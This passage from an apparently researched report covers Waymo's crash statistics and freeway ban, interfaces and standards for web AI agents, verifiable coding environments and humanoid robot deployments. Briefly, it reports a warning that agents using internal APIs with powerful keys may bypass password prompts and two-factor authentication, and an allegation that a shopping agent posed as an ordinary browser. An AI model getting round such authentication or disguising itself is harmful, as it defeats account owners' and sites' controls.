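The improvement also varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while the company would have expected human drivers to have 404. They were in 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with an expected 93. An automated freeway would have prevented hardly any of these crashes. The improvement was smallest in front-to-rear crashes, with 88 compared with an expected 169. Front-to-rear crashes make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes and include cases in which another driver hits a Waymo from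 behind, which its software can do little to prevent.

#### How the comparison works

The Waymo figures come from reports that US law requires it to file with the federal road safety regulator. The human figures come from police reports and estimates of the miles people drive. Waymo makes three main adjustments to the human figures so that the comparison is fair:

- It uses only passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, and leaves out freeways.
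- It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most, because crash rates are higher in dense districts.
- It raises the number of injury crashes to allow for the 32% that people don't report to the police.

The third adjustment accounts for only part of the gap. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.6 instead of 3.77, and Waymo's would still be about 74% lower. Waymo also finds 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag goes off, without any allowance for unreported cases. Airbags go off even in an empty car, so this result can't be due to Waymo's cars sometimes having nobody inside to hurt.

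Comparing Waymo with all human drivers sets a fairly low standard, because some are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and many drive old cars. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared Waymo's insurance claims over 25 million miles with those for human-driven cars of recent models only. Waymo's cars had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for injuries, so the age of the cars explains little of the gap. Waymo has no comparable figures for sober, attentive drivers, since nobody records how many miles they drive.

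Waymo ran this analysis itself, but it published the methods in peer-reviewed papers and the data are public. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, separately studied about 50 million miles. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, or 68% fewer, as reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singled out Austin as an exception, whereas Waymo's figures put Austin among its better cities. The two analyses cover different mileages, so they may differ in detail, but both found a large overall reduction.

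#### What the record leaves out

The figures measure the combined performance of the car, its map, the remote agents and the choice of streets, so they can't show how much each part contributes or how the car would do without the others. For example, all five cities have little or no snow. A person who learned to drive in Phoenix could go to Minneapolis in January and drive badly but probably adequately, but Waymo's record in Phoenix doesn't indicate whether its cars could do the same.

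Within the five cities, the comparison doesn't adjust for the time of day. Crash rates are higher late at night, so if robotaxis do an unusual share of their driving then, the comparison makes them look less safe than they are. It also pools every version of the software since the service began. Reimer thinks this makes firm conclusions difficult, because today's cars may behave differently from those that drove many of the recorded miles. Most of the miles are recent because the fleet has grown so fast, but a new version could still introduce a fault that the average would hide for months. Waymo also doesn't yet have enough miles to compare deaths separately.

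The most important omission is freeways. Waymo limited the analysis to surface streets because it had driven too few freeway miles for a useful comparison. The 82% figure therefore does not cover the freeway service that California shut down in November 2026, a little over four months after the data end.

### The freeway closure

Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025, after years of testing. In some ways freeways are the easiest roads to drive on. They have no cross traffic, no parked cars and almost no pedestrians, and everyone on one side goes the same way. People designed freeways this way so that human drivers could go fast with less to react to, and this restructuring helps a computer for the same reason.

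But road crews close lanes, and police sometimes slow traffic. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. Neither incident caused a collision or injury. Sataua reports that on 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred its driverless cars from freeways. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in all the areas that had them, five of its 13 by Aguilar Prieto's count. Its cars kept giving more than half a million rides a week on other streets.

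These are nearly the same two situations that Autor gave in 2014 as examples of the world differing from the map. After twelve years of progress, the cars were far better at handling other road users, but they could still respond wrongly to a detour or a police officer. The result was worse in one respect, because the 2014 car detected the mismatch and alerted its human operator, whereas these cars drove on into the closure. A system that can handle most surprises has less reason to stop at each one, so its designers have to make it good at detecting the ones it can't handle. We can't tell from two incidents how often Waymo's cars get this wrong, or how often people make the same mistake. Human drivers also enter construction zones, sometimes with fatal results.

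Similar incidents in May had already led Waymo to pause its freeway trips, make corrections and gradually resume the trips from late July. Little more than three months later, its cars were driving into closures again. This suggests that the fault was hard to fix, or at least that the company's tests before the relaunch did not imitate real roadworks well.

Waymo removed every freeway from its domain without changing the roads, and could restore them the same way. A port or metro could not respond so easily. A terminal that finds its automated cranes unsuitable has to keep using them or tear them out. An operator that has only chosen and described its domain can shrink it as soon as something goes wrong. But that description can become false overnight if a crew puts out cones, while a metro's rails stay in place.

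Waymo could reduce the problem by making its cars better at recognising roadworks. Road agencies could also make roadworks easier for machines to recognise, for example by publishing each closure in a standard digital format, as the US Department of Transportation has encouraged them to do. Publishing closures would cost far less than installing magnets or building dedicated lanes, but the records would be wrong whenever a crew started early, moved the cones or forgot to update them, and in an emergency there may be no time to publish anything. California has made the return of the service depend on Waymo showing that its vehicles can themselves detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, rather than on better records of closures.

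## Websites and software redesigned for AI agents

A website is easier to restructure than a road, because it consists of code and its owner can change it for every visitor at once. Unlike Kiva robots, which cannot work away from their prepared floor, current AI agents can already operate most websites through the pages that people use. The main reasons to redesign a site for agents are therefore cost, reliability and safety.

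### How an agent reads a page made for people

An agent in a web browser works in a loop in which its software shows a language model the current page, the model chooses an action such as clicking a button, and the software carries it out. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) distinguishes three ways of showing the page. Some agents receive a screenshot and, as *WebFovea* (2026) describes, click by giving pixel coordinates. Others receive the page's code, which browsers organise as a tree of elements called the Document Object Model (DOM). Others receive the accessibility tree, a simplified version of the DOM that browsers produce for screen readers, with each button, link and field labelled by its role.

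Lù, Kamath and colleagues (2025) argue in *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* that neither screenshots nor the DOM suits an agent well. A screenshot omits the contents of closed drop-down menus. The DOM includes them, along with a lot of code that only controls the page's appearance. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word, and a large DOM can exceed a million tokens. At $2 per million tokens, reading a million-token page at each of 20 steps costs $40.

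This is a pessimistic case because it assumes that the agent reads the whole DOM at every step, with no trimming and no discount for text the model has already read. *TimeWarp* (2026), which tests agents on sites rebuilt in the styles of different years, measured much shorter accessibility trees, at most about 25,000 tokens on an encyclopedia site and 3,100 on a shop. Twenty steps at 25,000 tokens each would cost $1 at the same price per token. The shop's page was four times as long in one design as in another, so a site's owner can change an agent's costs considerably without meaning to.

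### The Agentic Web Interface

Programs already have their own way to use many sites, the application programming interface (API), a set of commands for requesting data or actions. But site owners design APIs for software developers and usually offer fewer actions through them than through the pages. Lù and colleagues propose a further interface designed for agents, the Agentic Web Interface, with six principles:

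- It is standardised, so the same action works in the same way on different sites.
- It is human-centric, so a person can pause the agent or change the task.
- It is safe, with access controls and defences against malicious agents and content.
- It represents the page efficiently, giving the agent what the task needs and little else.
- It is cheap to host, even when many agents visit.
- It is easy for a site's developers to build and maintain.

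For example, a site could send an agent small versions of its pictures, make agents queue at busy times, and require the user to confirm before an agent deletes an account.

Lù and colleagues deliberately offer no prototype, so these are arguments rather than results. On safety, they argue that a site can limit what an agent sees and does, so a mistaken or misled agent can do less damage. *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (2026) similarly contrasts command-line tools, which give an agent their full capability by default, with interfaces that offer only declared operations.

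I think the argument is sound only if the agent has no other way to access the system. Leaving out a delete command does little to protect an account if the agent also controls the user's browser and has the password. An interface for machines can even remove existing protections. Lù and colleagues warn that an agent using a site's internal API with a powerful access key may bypass password prompts and two-factor authentication.

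### Changing the interface and keeping the model

*Beyond Browsing* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested how much the interface matters by giving GPT-4o different ways to do the same tasks. The tasks came from WebArena, a benchmark with working copies of several kinds of website. One agent browsed using the accessibility tree, another wrote code that called the sites' APIs, and a hybrid agent could do both.

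In one task, two agents had to count the changes a particular user had made to a project on GitLab, a site where programmers store and manage code. The browsing agent logged in, found the list of changes and scrolled until it had used all 15 steps, then answered zero. The API agent solved the task with three lines of code that fetched the list and counted the entries with that user's name.

| Site | Browsing | API | Both |
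|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 12.8% | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Map | 20.2% | 45.4% | 45.9% |
| Shop | 10.2% | 25.1% | 25.7% |
| Shop administration | 22.0% | 20.3% | 41.2% |
| Forum | 10.4% | 18.9% | 51.9% |
| Several sites at once | 10.4% | 8.3% | 16.7% |
| All tasks | 14.8% | 29.2% | 38.9% |

APIs doubled the success rate overall, but the benefit depended on their quality. GitLab had 988 well-documented commands, while the forum started with 18 and had none for voting on a post. When Song and colleagues added 13 more, the API agent's success rate on the forum rose from 9.4% to 18.9%. In a sample of 100 tasks, half were impossible through APIs alone. The shop's API, for instance, had no command for deleting reviews, so the hybrid agent used the API to find the product and then deleted its bad reviews on the web page. These results support adding an interface for machines, but they are not evidence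 that agents will stop needing ordinary pages.

*Building the Web for Agents* (Schultze, Schoenfeld and colleagues, 2025) presents VOIX, a framework close to what Lù and colleagues had proposed. VOIX adds two kinds of label to a page's code. One declares an action the agent can take, with its inputs, and the other describes the page's current state. A browser extension passes these labels to whichever model the user has chosen. The model receives only what the site has declared, and the user's conversation isn't shared with the site.

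Sixteen developers, some with little or no web experience, used VOIX to build six working applications in three days. Schultze and colleagues then timed requests in three of the applications. Rotating a triangle took 1.1 seconds with VOIX and 89 seconds with Comet, the AI browser from Perplexity. Creating a week's workout plan took 14 seconds with VOIX, almost four minutes with Comet and 21 minutes with BrowserGym, a research system. The browsing agents failed at some requests, and took roughly 3 to 90 times as long as VOIX on those they completed.

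The comparison is an imperfect test of the interface, because the systems ran different models, most tasks were timed only once, and the developers had built actions for requests much like the ones tested. But at least part of the gap arises because a single command replaces a long series of looking, clicking and checking. Schultze and colleagues expect maintaining the interface to be harder than building it. If a developer adds a button but forgets the matching declaration, the agent's version of the site becomes outdated. Declaring broad actions also speeds up an agent only on goals the developer foresaw.

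### Does the gain shrink as models improve?

Researchers have studied this question longest in programming agents. *SWE-agent* (2024) introduced the term "agent-computer interface" for a set of commands designed around a language model, which in its case were for finding, reading and editing code. With GPT-4 Turbo, *SWE-agent* fixed 12.47% of the 2,294 software problems in the SWE-bench benchmark, compared with 3.8% for the previous best system. On a sample of 300 problems, it solved 10.7 percentage points more of them than an agent with only the ordinary Linux command line.

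Much of the same team later built a far simpler agent whose only tool is the command line. According to the documentation for *mini-swe-agent 2.3.0*, it solves more than 74% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked problems. The documentation says the team emphasised special interfaces in 2024, but that better models no longer needed many of them a year later. The two scores come from different sets of problems, so the difference between them doesn't measure progress exactly. Still, SWE-bench now uses the simple agent to compare models, which suggests its organisers no longer think a special interface is essential.

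The most useful recent test for websites is *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026), which gave four models 729 tasks on three business systems, GitLab, ServiceNow and ERPNext. Each model worked in three ways: through a browser, through a terminal (a command line from which it could call the systems' APIs), and through ready-made sets of tools. The table gives the success rate and the average cost per task.

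| Model | Browser | Terminal | Ready-made tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.2%, $3.29 | 72.7%, $0.56 | 32.9%, $0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.9%, $3.97 | 78.7%, $1.22 | 39.2%, $0.58 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.4%, $0.43 | 73.5%, $0.19 | 38.8%, $0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.9%, $0.69 | 77.5%, $0.09 | 37.1%, $0.11 |

Three of the four models succeeded about as often with the browser as with the terminal. The change since 2024 is clearest on GitLab, where Bechard and colleagues adapted their tasks from WebArena. GPT-4o had done far better there with an API than by browsing, but the 2026 models succeeded in 81 to 85% of tasks with a browser and 71 to 80% with a terminal. The results can't be compared exactly because the tasks were adapted and checked in a new way, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large reversal. Browsing still cost more money, at two to eight times as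 much as using the terminal across all the tasks.

The ready-made tools did worst, even though they were the part designed specifically for agents. In one task, an agent told to order an iPad found it in the catalogue but had no tool for placing an order, so it filed a support ticket instead. ServiceNow's 83 narrow tools gave success rates below 19%, while ERPNext's seven general ones gave roughly 56 to 69%. When the researchers replaced the narrow tools with a single tool that could send any API request, nearly all of the gap disappeared. The researchers all work for ServiceNow, but they used tool sets that other people had published. They did not try to improve these sets, so better ones would probably get higher success rates. The result also exposes a difficulty with the safety argument for limiting agents' actions, since the iPad agent did no harm but also failed to complete its task.

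The way actions are presented can affect a model's performance even when the actions themselves are identical. Shi, Pang and Li (2026), in *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, offered six models the same actions either as named tools or as typed commands. In a simulated household, Qwen3-14B succeeded 56.7% of the time with commands but only 20.1% with tools. DeepSeek-v4-Flash, the best performer, succeeded 99.3% of the time with commands and 95.5% with tools. Model strength doesn't fully explain the difference, since the smallest model had a gap of only 3 points, and in a shopping simulation Qwen3-14B did slightly better with tools. A designer would have to test each model to know which format suits it.

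Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026) found in *The Devil Is in the Interface* that the layout of programming tools had little effect on how often three models fixed a bug, but did affect their consistency. Adding simple tools for searching and editing files raised the estimated chance of succeeding in all nine attempts from 2.0% to 9.4% for Qwen3Coder-30B, the weakest model, but only from 25.2% to 28.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The same tools reduced the weakest model's costs but increased those of the two stronger models, which could already combine several steps in one command.

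So far, the evidence mostly suggests that better models benefit less from a better interface. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026) is an exception. When a service refuses a request because it has received too many, it often returns a message telling the developer to wait before retrying, but an agent that can act only through its tools may have no way to wait. The agents in the study followed such messages, and only 6% recovered. When the message instead named the call to repeat, 88% recovered. Following instructions well normally helps an agent, but these instructions were written for developers. A bad interface may therefore hold back even models that can manage without a special one.

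### Which standards have people adopted?

The most established standard for agents is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft adopted it during 2025. A service that supports MCP gives any compatible agent a list of tools to call, with the name, description and inputs of each. Amazon, for example, opened its advertising APIs to agents this way in February 2026, according to PPC Land.

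Many companies have built MCP services with little redesign. *MCP Error Messages* cites a survey of 116 official MCP services in which 92% simply wrapped the commands of an existing API. MCP can also add costs. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) points out that the agent's software resends the list of tools to the model with every request, so a long list becomes expensive over a long task.

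MCP standardises much less than the container's corner fittings do. It fixes how a service describes a tool, but each service still decides what the tool does and which inputs it takes. In an example from Lù and colleagues, GitHub's tool for reading a file needs the project's owner and name, while GitLab's needs a project number. A language model can read both descriptions and adjust, whereas a narrow program would need a programmer to write separate code for each tool. The standard therefore works as well as it does only because the agents using it are already fairly general.

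WebMCP extends the idea to web pages. In a demonstration by Google Chrome Labs, a booking page declares a tool that takes a date, a time, a name and an email address, and the agent fills these in without finding the right buttons. Google and Microsoft lead the design, according to *Incubation*, a review by W3C TAG, a group at the World Wide Web Consortium. Chrome for Developers (2026) announced a public trial in June. Southern (2026) reported in *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites* that OpenAI, Shopify and Cloudflare were putting WebMCP into live products by August.

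WebMCP was still an experiment that autumn. Nabors (2026) notes in *Google and OpenAI Want Your Site to Talk to Agents* that it was a draft by a W3C community group, not a web standard, and that its commands kept changing. It also requires an open browser tab, according to The DropTimes' *Google Details WebMCP Origin Trial for Chrome 149 With DevTools Support*, so it doesn't suit agents that work without a visible browser.

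Companies have also published standards for payments. In September 2025, OpenAI and Stripe introduced the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which lets people buy from a shop inside ChatGPT. The same month, Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol, which attaches the user's signed authorisation to an order so that the shop and the bank can check what the user approved.

A site can adopt any of these standards gradually, whereas the automated highway needed special lanes and special cars at the same time. If a site has no declared tools, an agent can use its ordinary pages. This makes it easy for a site's owner to start, but it also gives the owner less reason to, since capable agents will use the site anyway.

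### Sites that resist agents

Some website owners don't want agents to visit. Lù and colleagues describe how automated visitors can slow a site for everyone else, and how owners respond with CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to tell people from machines. The puzzles get harder as agents get better at solving them, which shuts out some people too. A site can also publish a file called robots.txt that asks automated visitors to stay away, but the same request would apply to an agent helping a blind customer and a program copying the whole catalogue.

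Websites sometimes restrict AI agents more for commercial reasons than to limit server load. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, alleging that Perplexity's Comet shopping agent entered customers' accounts without Amazon's permission and was disguised as an ordinary browser. Perplexity argued that an agent working for a customer should have the same rights as the customer. In early 2026, eBay changed its user agreement to ban agents that place orders without human review.

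Amazon opened its advertising system to agents three months after it sued Perplexity. The two decisions are consistent, because agents that manage advertising help companies spend money with Amazon, whereas agents that shop may skip the advertisements. I expect many sites to allow agents in some places and block them in others.

*Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) proposes a file in which a site could state what agents may do and which interface it would like them to use. That would help cooperative agents to avoid mistakes, but a site that wants to keep out the others will still need to detect them, which is the subject of *Whose Agent Are You?*

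### Environments that check the work

Another advantage of software for agents is that a program can often check their work. A compiler rejects code that breaks the rules of the language, a test suite runs the code and compares the results with the expected ones, and a proof checker examines every step of a formal mathematical proof. An agent can therefore try something, read the error and try again, much like the telephone selector that Ashby described. Failed attempts do little harm as long as the agent works on a copy. Programmers built most of these checks to catch their own mistakes, so much of the restructuring was already in place when agents arrived.

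This method works especially well for rewriting a program in another language, because the new program's output can be checked against the old one's. In February 2026, Andreas Kling, the founder of the Ladybird web browser, described using AI agents to translate part of its JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust. Kling required the new code's output to match the old code's byte for byte, so a program could find mistakes by comparing the two. The translation was about 25,000 lines long and took two weeks, while doing it by hand would have taken Kling months. Kling still directed the work closely, giving the agents hundreds of small instructions.

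Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, gave agents much more independence in a project published the same month. Sixteen copies of Claude wrote a compiler for the C programming language, about 100,000 lines long, in nearly 2,000 sessions costing about $20,000. Carlini spent much of his effort on the agents' environment, such as tests with short, easily searched output.

The agents got stuck when they tried to compile Linux, because they all ran into the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the Linux files, chosen at random, with GCC, an established compiler, and only the rest with the new one. If the result failed, the fault had to involve the files that the new compiler had handled. Dividing the problem this way let different agents look for different bugs at the same time, without making the model any more capable.

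The finished compiler could build Linux, but the programs it produced ran more slowly than those GCC produced with its optimisations switched off. A test that checks only whether a program gives the right answer would miss this. Checks on business systems have similar gaps. Bechard and colleagues' main test confirmed that an agent had made the requested change, but not that it had left everything else alone. They examined the agents' other changes separately and found that unintended ones were rare. A proof checker is much stricter, but it doesn't establish whether the theorem is the one somebody wanted to prove.

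### Agents that do the restructuring

Software agents can improve the environment they work in. Bechard and colleagues let agents save notes while working on the tasks. Most of the notes recorded pitfalls, such as fields whose API names differed from their labels on the page. On ServiceNow, the notes reduced the average cost of a task from $0.78 to $0.44 and raised the success rate by 3.4 points. On GitLab, where the model already had good background knowledge, the agent wrote only two files and its costs rose slightly.

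Agents can also prepare an environment for other agents. When Song and colleagues found that the forum's API had no documentation, they had GPT-4o write it from the site's code. Lù and colleagues suggest that coding agents could build much of the Agentic Web Interface, which would make restructuring cheaper for site owners. *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) argues that developers should design software for machines from the start, and treats today's agent-computer interfaces as transitional.

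Many web pages fetch their data through unpublished internal APIs, which agents may be able to use without the site owner's help. *Internal APIs Are All You Need* (2026) proposes a marketplace where agents share the internal API routes they have discovered, so that others can pay a small fee and skip the browser. An agent would buy a route when the fees were less than the cost of rediscovering it. But the site's owner has not promised to keep these APIs stable, and can change them at any time to improve the site or to keep agents out.

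## The case for general-purpose machines

A software agent that finds no interface designed for it can use the web pages made for people. Supporters of humanoid robots want machines to have the same option in the physical world. Stairs, door handles, shelves and tools already fit the human body, so a robot with a similar body and abilities could use them as they are.

### A world already built for people

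Places already in use, such as old metro lines and working ports, are hard to restructure, which supports this argument. Most homes, hospitals and workshops are also in daily use, and no two are quite alike, so rebuilding a house to suit a simple robot would solve the problem only for that house.

A humanoid's maker would have to do the hard engineering only once, and could then sell the robot to the owner of any building. Because the building has not been modified for the robot, a person can pick up the same tools and finish the job if the robot breaks down. If the work changes, the owner can give the robot new instructions instead of calling the builders back.

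In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), the roboticist Rodney Brooks criticized the plan to build general-purpose humanoid robots but described its logic fairly. Companies could automate a job without changing how people do it if the robot could handle objects about as well as a person. Brooks notes that humanoid makers accept this condition. The chief executive of Figure, a Californian humanoid maker, described the choice as either millions of types of robot, each with its own task, or one humanoid that can do millions of tasks.

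### Humanoids at work in late 2026

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body, counts a robot as humanoid if it looks human-like and works autonomously in surroundings designed for people, with or without legs. By this definition, companies sold about 7,000 humanoids for industrial and professional use in 2025, according to Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026). All About Industries reported that the research firm Omdia counted 13,317 deliveries. The IFR's count leaves out consumer and military robots, which may explain part of the difference.

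Both numbers are tiny compared with those for ordinary industrial robots. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that factories installed more than 600,000 of these in 2025, about 85 for every humanoid in the IFR's count. But humanoid shipments are growing very fast. Counterpoint Research counted more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, according to HumanoidMegaHub, and theme parks, shops and other public venues accounted for most of the recent growth.

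Many of these robots do little work. Susanne Bieller, the IFR's secretary general, told Reuters that research institutions and companies collecting training data had bought many of the 2025 humanoids. Carmakers were running pilots with a handful of robots, or sometimes a few dozen. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) cites a higher estimate from Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, who thought customers had installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025 but only a few thousand were working.

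One of the longest-running commercial uses of a humanoid robot is at a GXO warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia. GXO, a logistics company, confirms that Agility Robotics' Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes there since 2024. Agility lists three robots at GXO. Neither company has published how many hours the robots worked, how fast they were or how often they needed help. Over two years of working days, 100,000 totes is about 200 a day for all the robots combined, which one person could probably move in a few hours. The true rate may be much higher, since the total is a minimum and the robots may not have worked every day, but the published figures don't rule out a pace that slow.

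GXO's chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, has said that the company's humanoids have not yet earned a return but that it expects one in a couple of years. GXO still plans to use Digit at two more sites from early 2027. It also has an agreement with another maker, Apptronik, for up to 1,000 robots over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). GXO has presumably seen performance figures that outsiders haven't, so its expansion counts in the robots' favour. But it is also trying humanoids from a third company, which suggests it hasn't decided which of them, if any, will pay.

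Agility reports more than 65,000 operating hours across nine customer sites (Crowe, 2026, *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*). According to Nexithon Technologies, Agility also claims about 98% accuracy at GXO "while on-task". That wording appears to exclude time when a robot is stopped or waiting for help, so a robot could need frequent rescue and still score high. Agility's net sales of $1.8 million in 2025 also suggest that its robots were doing only a modest amount of paid work.

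BMW tested Figure's robot Figure 02 for ten months in 2025 at its plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. The robot took sheet-metal parts and positioned them for welding. BMW reports that it moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours. That is roughly 72 an hour, or one every 50 seconds. BMW describes ten-hour shifts every weekday, but the robot can't have worked a full shift on every weekday of the pilot, because 1,250 hours is only 125 such shifts and ten months contain about 215 weekdays. BMW's account doesn't include how often a person had to step in.

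In China, a G2 robot from the company PIABOT completed 2,283 tasks in an eight-hour trial without an error, according to Nexithon Technologies. It cut the time needed for a seat-belt component from 18 seconds to 12.9. That may be fast enough for a production line, but the trial covered one shift of repetitive work, which narrow machines already do well. The case for humanoids depends much more on irregular work, and there are hardly any published results for that from commercial deployments yet.

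### Robots in homes they had not seen

A general-purpose robot also needs software that can do more than one job. Engineers used to program or train a robot separately for each task, often in the place where it would work. Many developers now train one large model on a wide range of tasks and places, hoping that what it learns from one will help with the others. These models are often called vision-language-action models, because they use camera images and instructions in words to produce movements.

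The American company Physical Intelligence noted that researchers, including its own, had tested most robot-control models in places that closely matched their training. It built its π0.5 model, released in 2025, to work in unfamiliar places. Robots using the model tried jobs such as cleaning a kitchen or bedroom in homes that were not in the training data. The company found that they could do a variety of tasks, though not always on the first try. It was not aiming for new skills or great dexterity, so the experiments mostly tested whether the robots could do familiar kinds of work in new homes.

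Figure published a larger test in September 2026. It rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and sent in robots running its new model, Helix 2.5, to tidy a living room, make a bed and fold towels. *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, from Tencent's technology news service 腾讯科技, describes the rules. Figure had trained the model on these three chores elsewhere, but had collected no data in the 30 homes and checked that the toys, towels and bedding had not appeared in the chore training. To pass the living-room test, a robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys. Figure gave no partial credit and failed any trial in which a person had to intervene for safety.

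The robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials (56%), according to the Chinese technology site 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). Figure also tested a model with the same design and the same training on the three chores, but without the earlier training on Index, the company's huge collection of recorded human behaviour. That model succeeded only 9% of the time. The comparison is good evidence that broad experience helps a robot in a new place. None of the three chores made up more than 1.9% of the Index training, so most of the benefit presumably came from practice at other things.

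Figure's previous model, Helix 02, needed training data from the place where it would work. Helix 2.5 matched its success rate without data from its workplace and with half as much data on the chores. Collecting data in each building is a way of preparing for the machine, as restructuring the building is, so the newer model needs less preparation.

The 56% success rate looks worse than it is in one respect, because the strict scoring counts a single missed toy as a failure. A robot that picks up each toy correctly 96% of the time will still leave at least one of 14 toys behind in almost half its attempts. For a household, one toy left on the floor may hardly matter. But each movement has to be much more reliable before anyone can leave a robot alone with a long job. Even at 99% per toy, the robot would clear the whole room only 87% of the time.

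The robots were also slow. In Figure's videos, tidying a room took about a minute and a half and folding four towels took more than five minutes, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). A person handed the robot its basket, but when a robot failed to grip the last object, it tried again from a different angle without help.

All of these numbers come from Figure, which ran the test and chose the chores. Others in the industry say its model does not generalise at all, according to 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026). Success in 30 new homes is hard to reconcile with that claim, unless the homes were unusually easy. An outside group could settle the matter by choosing the homes and objects itself.

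1X is already taking orders for NEO, a humanoid home robot that can't yet do everything alone. Salvador reports that the company advertises it for $20,000 and says it will arrive with basic autonomy. Owners can schedule a remote expert to supervise unfamiliar or complicated chores. This resembles the remote help for robotaxis, except that the helper may see inside private rooms. With a person handling the exceptions, the robot can work in a home that hasn't been adapted for it, and buyers can get help with a wide range of chores before it can do them all itself.

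### Touch, force and dexterity

Brooks thinks poor dexterity will hold humanoid robots back for decades. Engineers have worked on robot hands for more than 60 years, yet most industrial robots still use suction cups or two parallel fingers that open and close. According to Brooks, nobody has made jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for industrial work. Companies have sometimes adapted the objects instead. Soft shipping packages and suction grippers have developed together, so robots can now pick up the packages quickly.

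Brooks mainly objects to how companies train humanoids. Most of the training data show people's movements, either in videos or through a person operating the robot remotely. A video shows where a hand goes but not how hard it presses or what the fingertips feel. Brooks cites a colleague, Benjie Holson, who estimated from videos that such robots are accurate to about one to three centimetres. That is enough for folding towels, because the robot can check its grip by sight and needs little force, but it may not be enough for buttoning a shirt or turning a sleeve the right way out.

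Supporters of learned robots often reply that large amounts of data overcame similar doubts about speech and images. Brooks argues that those successes depended on more than data. Engineers first processed the audio for speech recognition systems in ways suited to human hearing, building on decades of work on telephones. If that is right, more video won't help robots learn touch, and a company that wants to teach them may first have to work out what to measure and how to record it.

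Brooks has a commercial interest, since his company sells wheeled warehouse robots, and he says investors have asked why it bothers with them when humanoids are coming. This doesn't invalidate his argument, but his prediction that this will take decades is much less secure than his account of what the data lack. Figure has since added cameras to its robots' palms and touch sensors to their fingertips, and *Introducing Helix 02* describes a model that uses both. These sensors address part of his objection, but they don't add touch to recordings of people made with cameras alone.

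The 30-home test doesn't refute Brooks either, because towels, pillows and toys are the kind of objects he and Holson thought robots could handle without much sense of touch. BMW's claim that Figure 02 positioned parts to within millimetres is a better challenge to the estimate of one to three centimetres, but those parts were rigid and the robot repeated the same movement thousands of times. Results with zips, keys or a crowded kitchen drawer in an unfamiliar home would be much stronger evidence against him.

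### Humanoids in prepared workplaces

BMW ran its pilot in the part of the plant that makes car bodies because it was already highly automated. Driverless carts delivered nearly all the materials there, the staff were used to new machines, and the company connected the robot through standard interfaces. According to Salvador, BMW also installed extra safety barriers and partitions and improved the plant's 5G coverage. The robot's main attraction is that it doesn't require rebuilding the workplace, but BMW started it in one of the most thoroughly restructured settings in manufacturing and modified that setting slightly further.

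Digit's work is similar. The Robot Report quotes Agility calling it a "general-purpose, human-centric robot", but its usual job is to move totes from a shelf to a conveyor. According to the research firm Sacra, mobile robots or workers first place the totes where Digit can find them, and Agility supplies kits with safety systems for the robot's work area. Digit's mitt-like grippers are enough because totes are all much the same shape. But its legs give it an advantage over wheeled robots, since it can walk over kerbs, ramps and the metal plates at loading docks.

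This doesn't show that humanoids will always need such places. A sensible company tries a new machine where failures do little damage and are easy to contain, just as robotaxi companies started with a few streets and a safety driver. Humanoids may also be most useful at first for tasks that restructuring hasn't automated. At Spartanburg, automated carts already brought the parts and other machines did the welding, so Figure 02 did the handling in between.

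Inside a prepared workplace, however, a humanoid has to compete with simpler machines. A robot has little need for legs on a flat factory floor, and Hexagon's AEON, the humanoid that BMW is now testing in Leipzig, moves on wheels and can swap its hands for other tools. BMWBlog reports that BMW aimed to have two AEONs in full production by the end of 2026. The industry federation IFR expects ordinary industrial robots to remain central to manufacturing and rules out mass adoption of humanoids as universal helpers in the near or medium term. Its members include companies that sell ordinary robots, but the small pilots so far are consistent with its forecast. Brooks expects plenty of robots to be called humanoids in fifteen years, though he thinks they will look neither like people nor like today's models.

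### Services or a single agent

Researchers had a similar argument about software before language models could do much work. In the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen responded to a proposal to make powerful AI safer by building tools that only answer questions or give advice, leaving people to decide what to do. Gwern thought such tools would lose to agents, which act on their own.

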